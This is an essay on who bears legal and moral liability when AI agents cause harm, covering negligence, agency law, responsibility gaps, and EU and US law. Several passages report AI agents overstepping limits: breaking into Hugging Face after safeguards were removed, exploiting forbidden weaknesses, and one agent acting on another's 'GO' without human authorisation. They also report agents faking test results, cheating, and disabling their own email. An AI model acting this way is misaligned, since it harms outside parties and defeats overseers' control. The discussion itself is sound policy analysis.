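This argument looks fairly strong against OpenAI, whose researchers helped write the ExploitGym paper, published two months before the break-in. According to Voss, ExploitGym reported that an earlier model had captured the hidden data 210 times, but in 90 of those cases had used a weakness other than the one specified. It also found that OpenAI's usual filters blocked every attempt to exploit a target. OpenAI then ran the July test with those filters off. Its defenders compare this to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test, since measuring what a model can do requires removing its restraints. But a crash test has to be walled off from the public, and OpenAI had already seen agents get round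 their barriers in May.

Calo expects the lack of precedent to help OpenAI but not later companies, because proving that such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing.

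Even after these incidents, a developer can foresee more than a shopkeeper can. The developer can run a model thousands of times and count the break-ins. A shopkeeper who follows the news knows that agents sometimes break rules, but not how often this agent does so when it has a web browser and a list of competitors. Reasonable care for a shop would probably mean giving the agent only the passwords it needs, leaving its safeguards on, and stopping it at the first sign of trouble. A shop that gave the agent full access to its computers and never checked the results would be easy to blame.

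The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes in *Agentic AI Part II* that an injured party might accuse a vendor of failing to warn deployers about foreseeable risks. If the vendor does warn a shop that deploys its agent, the harm becomes more foreseeable to the shop, so the warning should be specific enough to act on. An example is "This agent may use passwords it finds online, so block access to login pages." A statement that the agent may behave unexpectedly mostly gives the vendor a defence.

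Negligence has a more basic limit. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk of harm to outsiders. Suppose 10,000 careful shops each give an agent 100 tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 ends in a break-in at another business. Ten businesses a year would be harmed, and none could recover anything from a user, because every user took reasonable care.

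The victims could still try to show that the developer was at fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes find fault without understanding how a system works. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that deployers should bear a share if their own choices contributed to the harm.

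### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, a person who authorises an agent to act for them is called the principal, and is bound by what the agent does within the authority granted. If the car-parts shop sends a buyer to order 50 headlights, it has to pay for them. It may have to pay for 500 if it led the seller to believe that the buyer could order that many. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it protects outsiders who can't know what the principal told the agent in private.

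An AI can't be an agent in the legal sense, because agency is a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty and can be sued. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's standard restatement of agency law, therefore calls agentic AI an "instrumentality" of its developer and user, not the legal agent of either. Mik (2026) reviews her argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and largely agrees.

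DeMott thinks courts could still use apparent authority to hold a business to what its AI tells outsiders. Mik doubts that they need to, because customers of an online shop usually think they are dealing with the shop, not with a separate agent inside its website. The tribunal in the Air Canada case likewise treated the chatbot as part of the website. Mik adds that if the AI is a tool, its user is liable without any need for agency law.

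That works for orders and promises. If the shop's AI orders 500 headlights on the shop's account, the seller can point to an order from the shop. It works less well for the break-in, because the rival never relied on any appearance of authority, and a tool's owner isn't automatically liable for all the damage it does. For example, someone whose well-maintained car has an unforeseeable brake failure generally isn't negligent. Calling the AI a tool means it can't be blamed, but the rival still has to show why the shop should pay.

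Treating AI systems as legal agents could also have strange results. The law often treats principals as knowing what their agents know, so it might treat the shop as knowing everything its AI had read, including the note in which someone posted the rival's password. DeMott points out that this rule would simplify lawsuits. But the shop would then "know" things that no employee had seen or could easily extract from the model.

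The developer may also influence the agent in ways its user can't see. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has secretly configured it to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. A human agent who secretly served two principals would breach a duty of loyalty. A user who doesn't know about the settings can't realistically correct for them.

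### Could the user be liable like an employer?

If one of the shop's staff had used the leaked password to get the customer list, the rival could probably have claimed against the shop under vicarious liability. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) says courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents that act for developers or users.

Employer liability is hard to apply to AI agents. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable for an employee's action only if the employee committed a tort, which is a civil wrong such as negligence or trespass. An AI has no legal duties to breach, so there is no tort for the employer to answer for. A legislature could change this by giving AI agents duties, or by telling courts to judge their actions as though a person had performed them.

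Courts would then have to decide which of an agent's actions belong to its job. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares a nightclub bouncer who handles a guest too roughly with one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The club is liable for the first but not the second. Voss adds that OpenAI's agents used forbidden means to pursue the goal OpenAI had set, which puts them closer to the rough bouncer. The same would be true of the shop's price-collecting agent.

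Such a rule would suit OpenAI better than the shop. Employers have to pay partly because they choose, train and supervise their staff and profit from the work. The shop chooses the agent and profits from it, but the developer trains it and supplies much of the supervision. The agent is more like a temporary worker from an agency that did all the training and won't let the shop see the worker's file, so it would be odd to make the shop pay for all the harm it causes.

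### A crime with nobody liable

Weil has warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, yet "no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the warning from a Bloomberg report. The careful car-parts shop shows how this could happen. Its owner had no intent, took reasonable precautions, and had neither a legal agent nor an employee. The rival could sue the developer, but would bear the loss if the developer was also careful and no court found its product defective.

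The warning probably doesn't describe the Hugging Face incident, where a negligence claim is plausible. Hugging Face also knows whom to sue, and OpenAI can pay and has publicly described the safeguards it turned off. A victim of a small company's agent might have none of these advantages. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct, and members of Congress have proposed bills with a similar aim.

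Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on whoever designed the agent's instructions, granted its authority and controlled the evidence. In OpenAI's case, one company did all three. In the shop's case, the owner granted the authority, the owner and the developer each wrote some of the instructions, and the developer may hold most of the evidence.

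### When agents give each other work

So far the shop has used only one agent. But agents increasingly pass work to other agents, so the user may never have dealt with the one that did the damage.

In July, one of OpenAI's agents became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Another agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had authorised anything. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and is training its models to do so.

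A restriction can also get lost when agents hand a task to one another. Suppose the shop tells its agent to use only public pages, and each handover has a 95 percent chance of preserving that instruction. The chance that it survives four handovers is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. In nearly one case in five, the last agent wouldn't have the instruction, even though the shop gave it clearly.

Human agency law handles this by making an agent who appoints a subagent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, so each person in the chain can hold the next one responsible. In a chain of AI agents, none of the agents can pay or give evidence. The shop would have to trace the chain through the companies that supplied each agent, and some of them may never have had a contract with the shop.

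*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which responsibility could fall on four different parties. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. Someone other than an agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, and the agent disabled its own email setup to protect the secret. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the developer of the agent software that allowed such drastic commands, or the company whose model responded this way, but they leave the question open. The study was exploratory and set out to find failures, so it can't show how common they are.

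The owner in that case hadn't given the instruction. If the owner knew that strangers could message the agent and still left it able to destroy things, the owner deserves some of the blame. But granting too much access is a different and usually smaller fault than ordering the destruction.

The Hugging Face break-in had mixed causes too. OpenAI reduced the safeguards and missed early signs. The test's makers had unintentionally included tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Software from another company had an unknown flaw that let the agents out, and some Hugging Face users' passwords were already public. Courts are used to dividing responsibility among several parties, as the jury did between Tesla and the driver, but they can do so here only if somebody can establish what each party contributed.

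### Does whoever starts an agent accept the risk?

A simpler answer is to hold the deployer liable whatever the cause. According to Willison (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hires human writers is liable for their errors. Schneier and Sanders warn that if it could escape that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace its writers, lawyers or doctors.

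*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further, proposing that anyone who deploys an AI should be liable as if they had taken its actions themselves. Where the law requires intent, courts would ask whether the AI had it. One reply objects that this would treat the Hugging Face break-in as deliberate and expose OpenAI to punitive damages far above the harm done. It argues for a negligence standard instead, with strict liability only for the riskiest activities.

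There are good reasons to make deployers pay. The shop chose to use an agent and hoped to profit from it, and the rival had no part in that decision. Victims would know whom to sue, and deployers would think harder before connecting an agent to the internet. An owner who could have collected the prices by hand can't easily object to being held responsible for using an agent instead. For most everyday uses, the harm would also be small enough for a business to absorb or insure against.

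But the no-fault proposal depends on giving full responsibility to the single party most able to prevent harm. OpenAI is clearly that party in its own tests, though a customer using an agent often isn't. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should really bear all these risks.

Tests by the security company Gray Swan suggest how much depends on the developer. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), Gray Swan ran agents based on different models through the same 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated on their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A user doing exactly the same thing would get about 8 cases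 of cheating in 1,000 such runs with the best model and 628 with the worst.

Cheating in a test scenario differs from breaking into a company, and the rates in ordinary work may be much lower. The figures also support holding users responsible in one respect, because users usually choose the model. Now that the rates are public, a business that gives one of the worst models wide access for sensitive work would find it harder to claim it didn't know the risk. Choosing a well-known brand isn't enough, as Google's results show.

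Still, the shop can choose only among the models that developers offer, and even the best one sometimes cheated. If a court made the shop pay the rival, the liability limits in the developer's terms could leave the shop with most of the loss.

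## Does anyone remain to blame when the user is not?

A court can make someone pay for an agent's break-in without deciding that anyone deserves blame for it. For two decades, philosophers have argued about whether some harms caused by AI leave nobody to blame at all. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the idea its name. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
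2. Machines that learn sometimes act in ways that nobody could control or foresee.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where holding the user responsible works well. Users learn from the manual what the machine will do, and this transfers control from the manufacturer to them. Even a candle has a kind of unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

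No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias describes lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic by trial and error. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it can't predict that a lift will one day strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Human supervision doesn't always solve this either. Matthias also describes a system that looks for lung cancer cells in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were there to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the system. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, but thinks it is unjust to hold people responsible for actions they couldn't sufficiently control.

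Both premises depend on what a person has to foresee. If they must foresee the machine's precise action, the first premise is too strict. A driver who speeds past a school can't foresee which child will step into the road, but is still to blame for hitting one. As Köhler argues, people who know that a system is unpredictable can be at fault for using it where it could do serious harm. If foreseeing the general risk is enough, the second premise is often false, because a developer can run a system thousands of times and count the failures. Such statistics don't guarantee that a machine won't err, which is why Matthias dismisses them in a footnote, but people can be reckless without being certain that harm will follow.

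In some remaining cases, the risk was low and everyone took reasonable care, but someone got hurt anyway. Köhler accepts that nobody is to blame for these, but calls them accidents rather than responsibility gaps. Matthias likewise holds that nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss, when a remote-controlled Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

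The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI can create responsibility gaps but don't find them especially troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people tolerate this if the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this argument assumes society can set standards of reasonable care for AI as it does for bridges, which is the very point in dispute.

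Their reply seems right for now. After a bridge collapses, investigators can check whether it met established building standards. Without similar standards for AI agents, a company that tested its agent too little could call the resulting harm an accident. The responsibility gap is probably narrower than Matthias thought, but it is hard to tell which cases belong in it.

### Which gaps could the user fill?

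Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. They also deny that learning machines are the only cause of these gaps, since large bureaucracies have long produced harms that many people contributed to but no one was clearly to blame for.

Matthias described the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. For example, an automated car's driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, a regulator and the other drivers whose data trained the system might all contribute to a crash that none of them could have predicted or prevented alone. The user-responsibility rule can't fill this gap. If the driver didn't meet the conditions for blame, blaming them only makes them a scapegoat, as in a moral crumple zone.

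A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own decisions, such as when a doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system reached a diagnosis. The rule can fill part of this gap. The doctor can explain why she used the system, what else she checked and why she trusted the result, though she can't give reasons that the system doesn't show. A hospital can require this explanation without threatening to punish her.

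Citizens face a public accountability gap when they can't get an explanation from a public body. Officials who once met citizens and used their own judgement have lost much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, some of whom work at private companies that won't disclose how their systems work. If a program rejects someone's benefit claim, the clerk may have entered every detail correctly and not know the reason. Holding the clerk responsible wouldn't get the claimant an explanation, but the agency could refuse to buy software whose decisions it can't explain.

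The fourth gap, in active responsibility, concerns duties to prevent harm. People may be unaware of these duties, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. The rule is most useful here, since an employee who knows in advance that checking is part of the job is more likely to do it. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also describe soldiers who know the law and still use an AI weapon illegally because they lack training or can't resist pressure from superiors. Reminding these soldiers of their responsibility wouldn't be enough. A rule for users also wouldn't apply to another of their examples, a technology manager who sincerely believes that protecting the public from a product's side effects is someone else's job.

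Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for "meaningful human control", which means fitting the whole system of people and machines to human reasons and abilities. Developers and deployers would have to do most of this work, because users rarely design the systems they use.

### Why insist that AI is a tool?

Defenders of the instrumental view worry more that companies will pass responsibility to their machines than that it will disappear. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr argues that the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily the systems' creators can dodge responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson for the ideas that AI systems are property and that society chooses whether to give them moral status rather than discovering that they have it.

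An AI doesn't suffer when people blame it, and it has no money unless someone provides it. The company that develops it decides whether it speaks in the first person, has a name and apologises for mistakes, and may earn more if users grow attached to it. Blaming the AI therefore costs the company nothing and lets it keep the profits. Air Canada tried to shift blame in a similar way when it argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

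Margaryan distinguishes three ways of talking about AI: as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. Calling AI a competitor seems to transfer agency from people to machines, but Margaryan thinks the agency goes to whoever designs and controls the machines. Calling it a collaborator is also misleading, because collaborators need a similar capacity for intention and moral responsibility.

This is a good argument against blaming machines, but it doesn't single out the user. Wasserziehr's complaint is about the creators, and Margaryan's remark about who gains agency also points to them. If an institution tells its staff that AI is just a tool and that staff alone must answer for it, the creators still escape blame, because it falls on the staff instead of the machine.

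### Is an AI a partner or an instrument?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm defends a version of the collaborator view that still holds people responsible. In Köhler's summary, Nyholm argues that current AI systems have "supervised agency", meaning that they pursue goals within set rules while someone with authority can stop them or take over. Nyholm treats this as a way of acting together and compares it to an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult who started and supervises the robbery is responsible.

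On Nyholm's account, someone in a self-driving car who is supervising the drive and can take over is responsible for how the car drives. But if the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it to drive as the company prefers, the manufacturer is responsible rather than the user.

Köhler accepts that AI systems have supervised agency but denies that people act together with them. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, two parties act together only if each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and both know all this. A passenger in a self-driving car intends to use it to get home, while the car has at most the goal of reaching an address. Neither needs to intend that they make the trip together. Köhler concludes that the car is an instrument, even if it is also a simple kind of agent, and that its makers and users have the ordinary duties that come with risky instruments.

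Nyholm and Köhler mostly agree about who is responsible in these examples. Their disagreement matters more for excuses, because a human partner, unlike an instrument, can share the blame. An employer who calls an AI agent a "teammate" may suggest that the agent is partly responsible, but it has no responsibility on either account.

David Gunkel, another philosopher, thinks recent machines challenge the instrumental view, though he doesn't reject it outright. Leibo and colleagues retell his example of American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who gave names and battlefield promotions to robots called Packbots. Some soldiers risked their lives to protect the robots. They knew the robots couldn't suffer, but Gunkel suggests that the robots had become part of the life of the unit. People clearly don't treat every machine as a mere tool. Their attachment might justify rules about how to treat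 robots, but it doesn't show that a robot can be held accountable for a mistake.

The instrumental view is harder to apply to an AI that nobody is using. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no user to hold responsible, and its developer may be impossible to trace.

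### Could the AI itself be held accountable?

Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could act against the agent directly, as they already do with ships. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious or deserves punishment. A court could similarly shut an agent down or seize its money. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense.

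Leibo and colleagues add that agents could be required to hold registered capital or insurance. They take the idea from Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a separate fund for doing business and was liable only up to its value. If an agent held $50,000 and caused $200,000 of damage, the victim would still be $150,000 short unless a person or company paid the rest. All four work at Google DeepMind, which builds AI and could benefit from a limit on liability, but they are mainly concerned with agents that have no identifiable owner.

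Seizing a ship works because the owner loses something valuable, but an agent can be copied at very little cost. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent under sanction might clone itself and obtain a new identity. The agent's capital would also usually have to come from a deployer or developer, so holding the agent accountable in this way mostly makes people set money aside before anything goes wrong.

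Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, proposes that people treat AI agents as accountable within a useful fiction, much as children agree that the living-room floor is lava. No AI agent is really morally responsible for anything, but the fiction would let people apply moral rules to agents and would make clear who is responsible when one fails. Suppose a psychiatrist prescribes the wrong drug on an AI agent's advice. If everyone understood from the start that the agent was only a fictional provider of care, they would be less likely to treat it as an oracle, and the psychiatrist and the wider system of care would take responsibility for its advice.

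Fisher's fiction can also state that the agent is not responsible and name the developer, deployer or user instead. Most of the benefit seems to come from naming a responsible person, which a hospital could do in an ordinary policy. Fisher also makes developers the fiction's main authors, so a developer could write a story in which the agent takes the blame, as Wasserziehr fears. Fisher insists that the pretence must not deceive users, but being open about it wouldn't compensate a harmed patient.

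### Whom do people blame?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Most participants read about an AI that had hacked hundreds of bank accounts, and the rest read about a man who had done so. They all rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how far it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without it. Each party was rated separately, so a participant could blame everyone heavily.

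| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The user mentioned wanting campaign funds, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| The user ordered the hacking, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
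| The user asked for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| The user asked for money, and a language model directed a separate tool to hack | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool | Not in the story |

When the AI chose the crime, participants blamed the user much less than when the user had ordered it. But they blamed the user about equally whether he had asked the AI for money or only told it about his political plans. They also judged people more harshly than AI for the same choice. With the roles reversed, an AI told a man to "generate money quickly" and he decided to hack the bank. His blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

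Adding a careless developer reduced the user's blame from 50 to 36 and his rating as a cause from 51 to 38. The AI's ratings didn't change reliably. The user's ratings fell even though the new story also made him look worse, since he had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised when the developer expected users to watch it. The evidence is limited because Carro and Lagnado compared separate groups of participants, the stories differed in other details, and the falls in blame and causation only narrowly reached statistical significance. A developer's fault made no real difference to how much participants blamed a user who had ordered the hacking.

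Carro and Lagnado think their results count against a responsibility gap, because participants kept holding people responsible. But Matthias's argument is about whether anyone can fairly be blamed, and people sometimes blame others unfairly. The developer had also been at fault in both stories, so neither tested a case in which everyone had taken care.

The last row of the table gives another reason not to treat the ratings as a guide to fairness. The user made the same request as before, but his blame rating fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the AI as two connected parts. How engineers divide up an AI system shouldn't affect how much blame its user deserves.

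Carro and Lagnado say they aim to explain people's judgements, not prescribe them. Their results suggest that jurors who hear only about the user may blame him more than jurors who also hear what the developer failed to do. Workplace guidance that mentions only users could have a similar effect on managers, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Can a rule be unfair as blame but sound as a way to assign costs?

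The 10,000 careful shops have agents that break into ten other businesses a year. If each break-in cost the victim $50,000 and the shops had to pay, ten of them would each face a $50,000 bill without having done anything wrong. If every shop carried insurance, the $500,000 total would come to $50 per shop, plus the insurer's expenses. The victims would get their money, and no shop would face ruin or an accusation of carelessness. Blaming the ten shops would still be unfair, because they took the same care as the other 9,990.

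So a rule that assigns blame unfairly can still be a sound way to assign costs. But a rule for assigning costs should also give people who can prevent the harm a reason to do so, and one that charges only users can fail to do this. If the developer could halve the number of break-ins, doing so would save the shops $250,000 a year but might gain the developer little. Insurers could help by charging more to cover riskier agents, if they had reliable figures on how often each agent misbehaves.

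Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new legal rules alone can close responsibility gaps. An insurance payment compensates a victim but doesn't explain what happened or make anyone fix the agent. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby propose that when opaque AI causes harm in healthcare, the people and organisations involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility, even if they aren't strictly to blame. A hospital could do this by apologising, explaining what it knows, paying compensation and changing how it uses the system. The responsibility has to be voluntary, which rules out making a nurse answer for the system as a condition of keeping her job.

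## Where does the law already look beyond the user?

A hospital that apologises and pays after an AI error does so by choice. Legislators can remove that choice, and several have tried to hold developers and deployers responsible for harm that guidance tends to treat as the user's responsibility. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does this most clearly, but only for cars. For other AI, a California law is in force and a European directive starts to apply in December 2026, but most American measures are bills that may never pass.

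The case of the car-parts shop whose agent broke into a rival's system is a useful test for all of them. The owner took reasonable care and never asked for the break-in, and the rival hadn't agreed to anything.

### California removes an excuse

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, as Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

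So if the rival sued the shop in California, neither the owner nor the developer could argue in defense that the agent acted on its own. But the law creates no new right to compensation. The rival would still have to prove negligence or some other ground for a claim, so a careful shop would probably win. The owner could still argue that the shop took ordinary care, that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, or that the rival was partly at fault, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about AI and robotics law.

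AB 316 may have little practical effect, because a defendant can use much the same evidence to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But to judge that argument, the court must consider what a careful owner or developer should have known, a question the defendant could otherwise avoid by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot in a similar way and lost without any such statute, so AB 316 mainly saves victims from having to argue the point again.

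The law also doesn't settle who pays. Srinivasan imagines one company's agent handing a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. If someone is harmed, none of the companies can blame the AI's autonomy, but each can blame the other two. Product liability law's rules for faulty components assume that somebody chose the components in advance, but here an agent chose them while it was working. To show which agent caused the harm, the victim would need a record of what passed between the agents, and most such systems don't keep one.

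### Europe treats software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers, as Hennis explains in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026). Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

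Suppose a patient in Spain uses an AI app that calculates insulin doses, and it recommends ten times her usual dose. To get compensation, she must show that the app was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The developer can't avoid liability by saying that the app learned to recommend that dose on its own. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

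The patient would struggle to prove a defect from outside, since the company holds the test results. If her evidence makes the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court will presume that the app was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
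- The app broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury, as a tenfold dose suggests.

If the case is still too technical for her to prove after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

The user keeps some responsibility. If the patient ignored a clear warning, the court can reduce her compensation or refuse it. But someone else's carelessness doesn't reduce what the company owes her. If a nurse should have noticed the dose, the company must still pay the patient in full, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. The company also can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes her, so a clause capping liability at $100 would have no effect.

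A deployer can take on the developer's liability by changing the product. According to Hennis, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained the dosing system on its own data could therefore count as the system's manufacturer.

The Directive wouldn't help the rival in the break-in case, because it compensates only people, not companies. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover false statements that drive away someone's customers, or discrimination by hiring software. The preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a chatbot's wrong medical answer is a software defect or just wrong information.

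The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these cases. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whom the product rules don't cover still depend mostly on each country's ordinary negligence law, under which a careful shop may owe them nothing.

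### Who has to make human oversight work?

The EU's AI Act mostly assigns duties to prevent harm, and regulators can fine companies that breach them. A "provider" is the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a "deployer" is whoever uses the system under their own authority. Private, non-professional users have no duties as deployers.

For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

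These duties resemble the three conditions for blame. Authority gives the overseer control, competence and training help with knowledge, and support is part of a fair opportunity. If a hospital assigns oversight to someone who isn't allowed to overrule the system, the hospital has broken its duty, whatever that person signed. Time isn't on the list, though a regulator could reasonably count it as support.

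The Act shares a weakness that Ben Green found in earlier policies, since an overseer can have the required training, know about automation bias and still trust the system too much. The Act would work better if regulators asked companies to show how many errors their overseers catch, not just that they have appointed overseers.

A deployer can also become a provider under the AI Act if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Hennis gives an example of how responsibility might divide between the two roles. A sales team lets an agent merge duplicate customer records, and the agent destroys a customer's history. The developer would be responsible for faulty merging, and the team would be responsible for giving the agent write access without a review step and for not testing the instruction first.

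Most of these oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but Axios reported this year that the EU had begun enforcing other parts of the Act while the rules for high-risk systems had yet to take effect. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, they could also help injured people get compensation, because a patient who shows that a system broke the Act's safety requirements could ask a court to presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

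### What would the American bills change?

None of the main federal bills on AI liability had become law by October 2026.

| Bill | Stage | Who would answer, and for what | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Developers, for careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product, and dangerous defects even if they took care | Liable for substantial modification or deliberate misuse, or if nobody can make the developer pay |
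| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in autumn 2026 | Developers and operators, for hacking by agents | Liable for reckless deployment |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Developers, for harm their agents cause, even if they took reasonable care | Victims could more easily sue the developer |
| AI AGENT Act | Public since June 2026 | Agents would have to act loyally towards users | No general rule on who pays for harm |
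| Senator Lummis's bill | Introduced in June 2025 | Developers would get protection from some claims | Licensed professionals stay responsible |

The most detailed proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. It would apply product liability law to AI nationwide. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't easily argue that the agent's break-in was unrelated to its design.

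The bill provides for both negligence and strict liability. A victim claiming careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The developer would be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had taken "all possible care". Courts could also infer a defect from the kind of accident, much as they might infer fault when an autonomous car runs a red light.

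The bill's definition of "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes. A deployer would be liable as a developer only for substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. Using it as the developer intended counts as neither, and if the developer names no intended use, a court would infer one from how the developer marketed the system. The car-parts shop would avoid liability under this bill if the developer had sold the agent for online research. If the developer was also in the lawsuit and could pay, the court would have to dismiss the case against the shop. The shop could still face a claim under state law for its own carelessness.

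This protection disappears if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The shop could then owe whatever the developer would have owed, including for a defect it had no way to find. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but would get little from a bankrupt company. The rule gives victims someone to sue and gives businesses a reason to avoid developers that can't pay. But it would be harsh on a small business, and harsher on a private individual, whom the definition also covers.

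The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability under it. Developers normally needn't warn about a risk that is obvious to an ordinary user, but under the bill a court would presume that no risk is obvious to someone under 18. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the bill would cover lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the harm came earlier. Developers could fairly object that they can't change how they built a product in the past.

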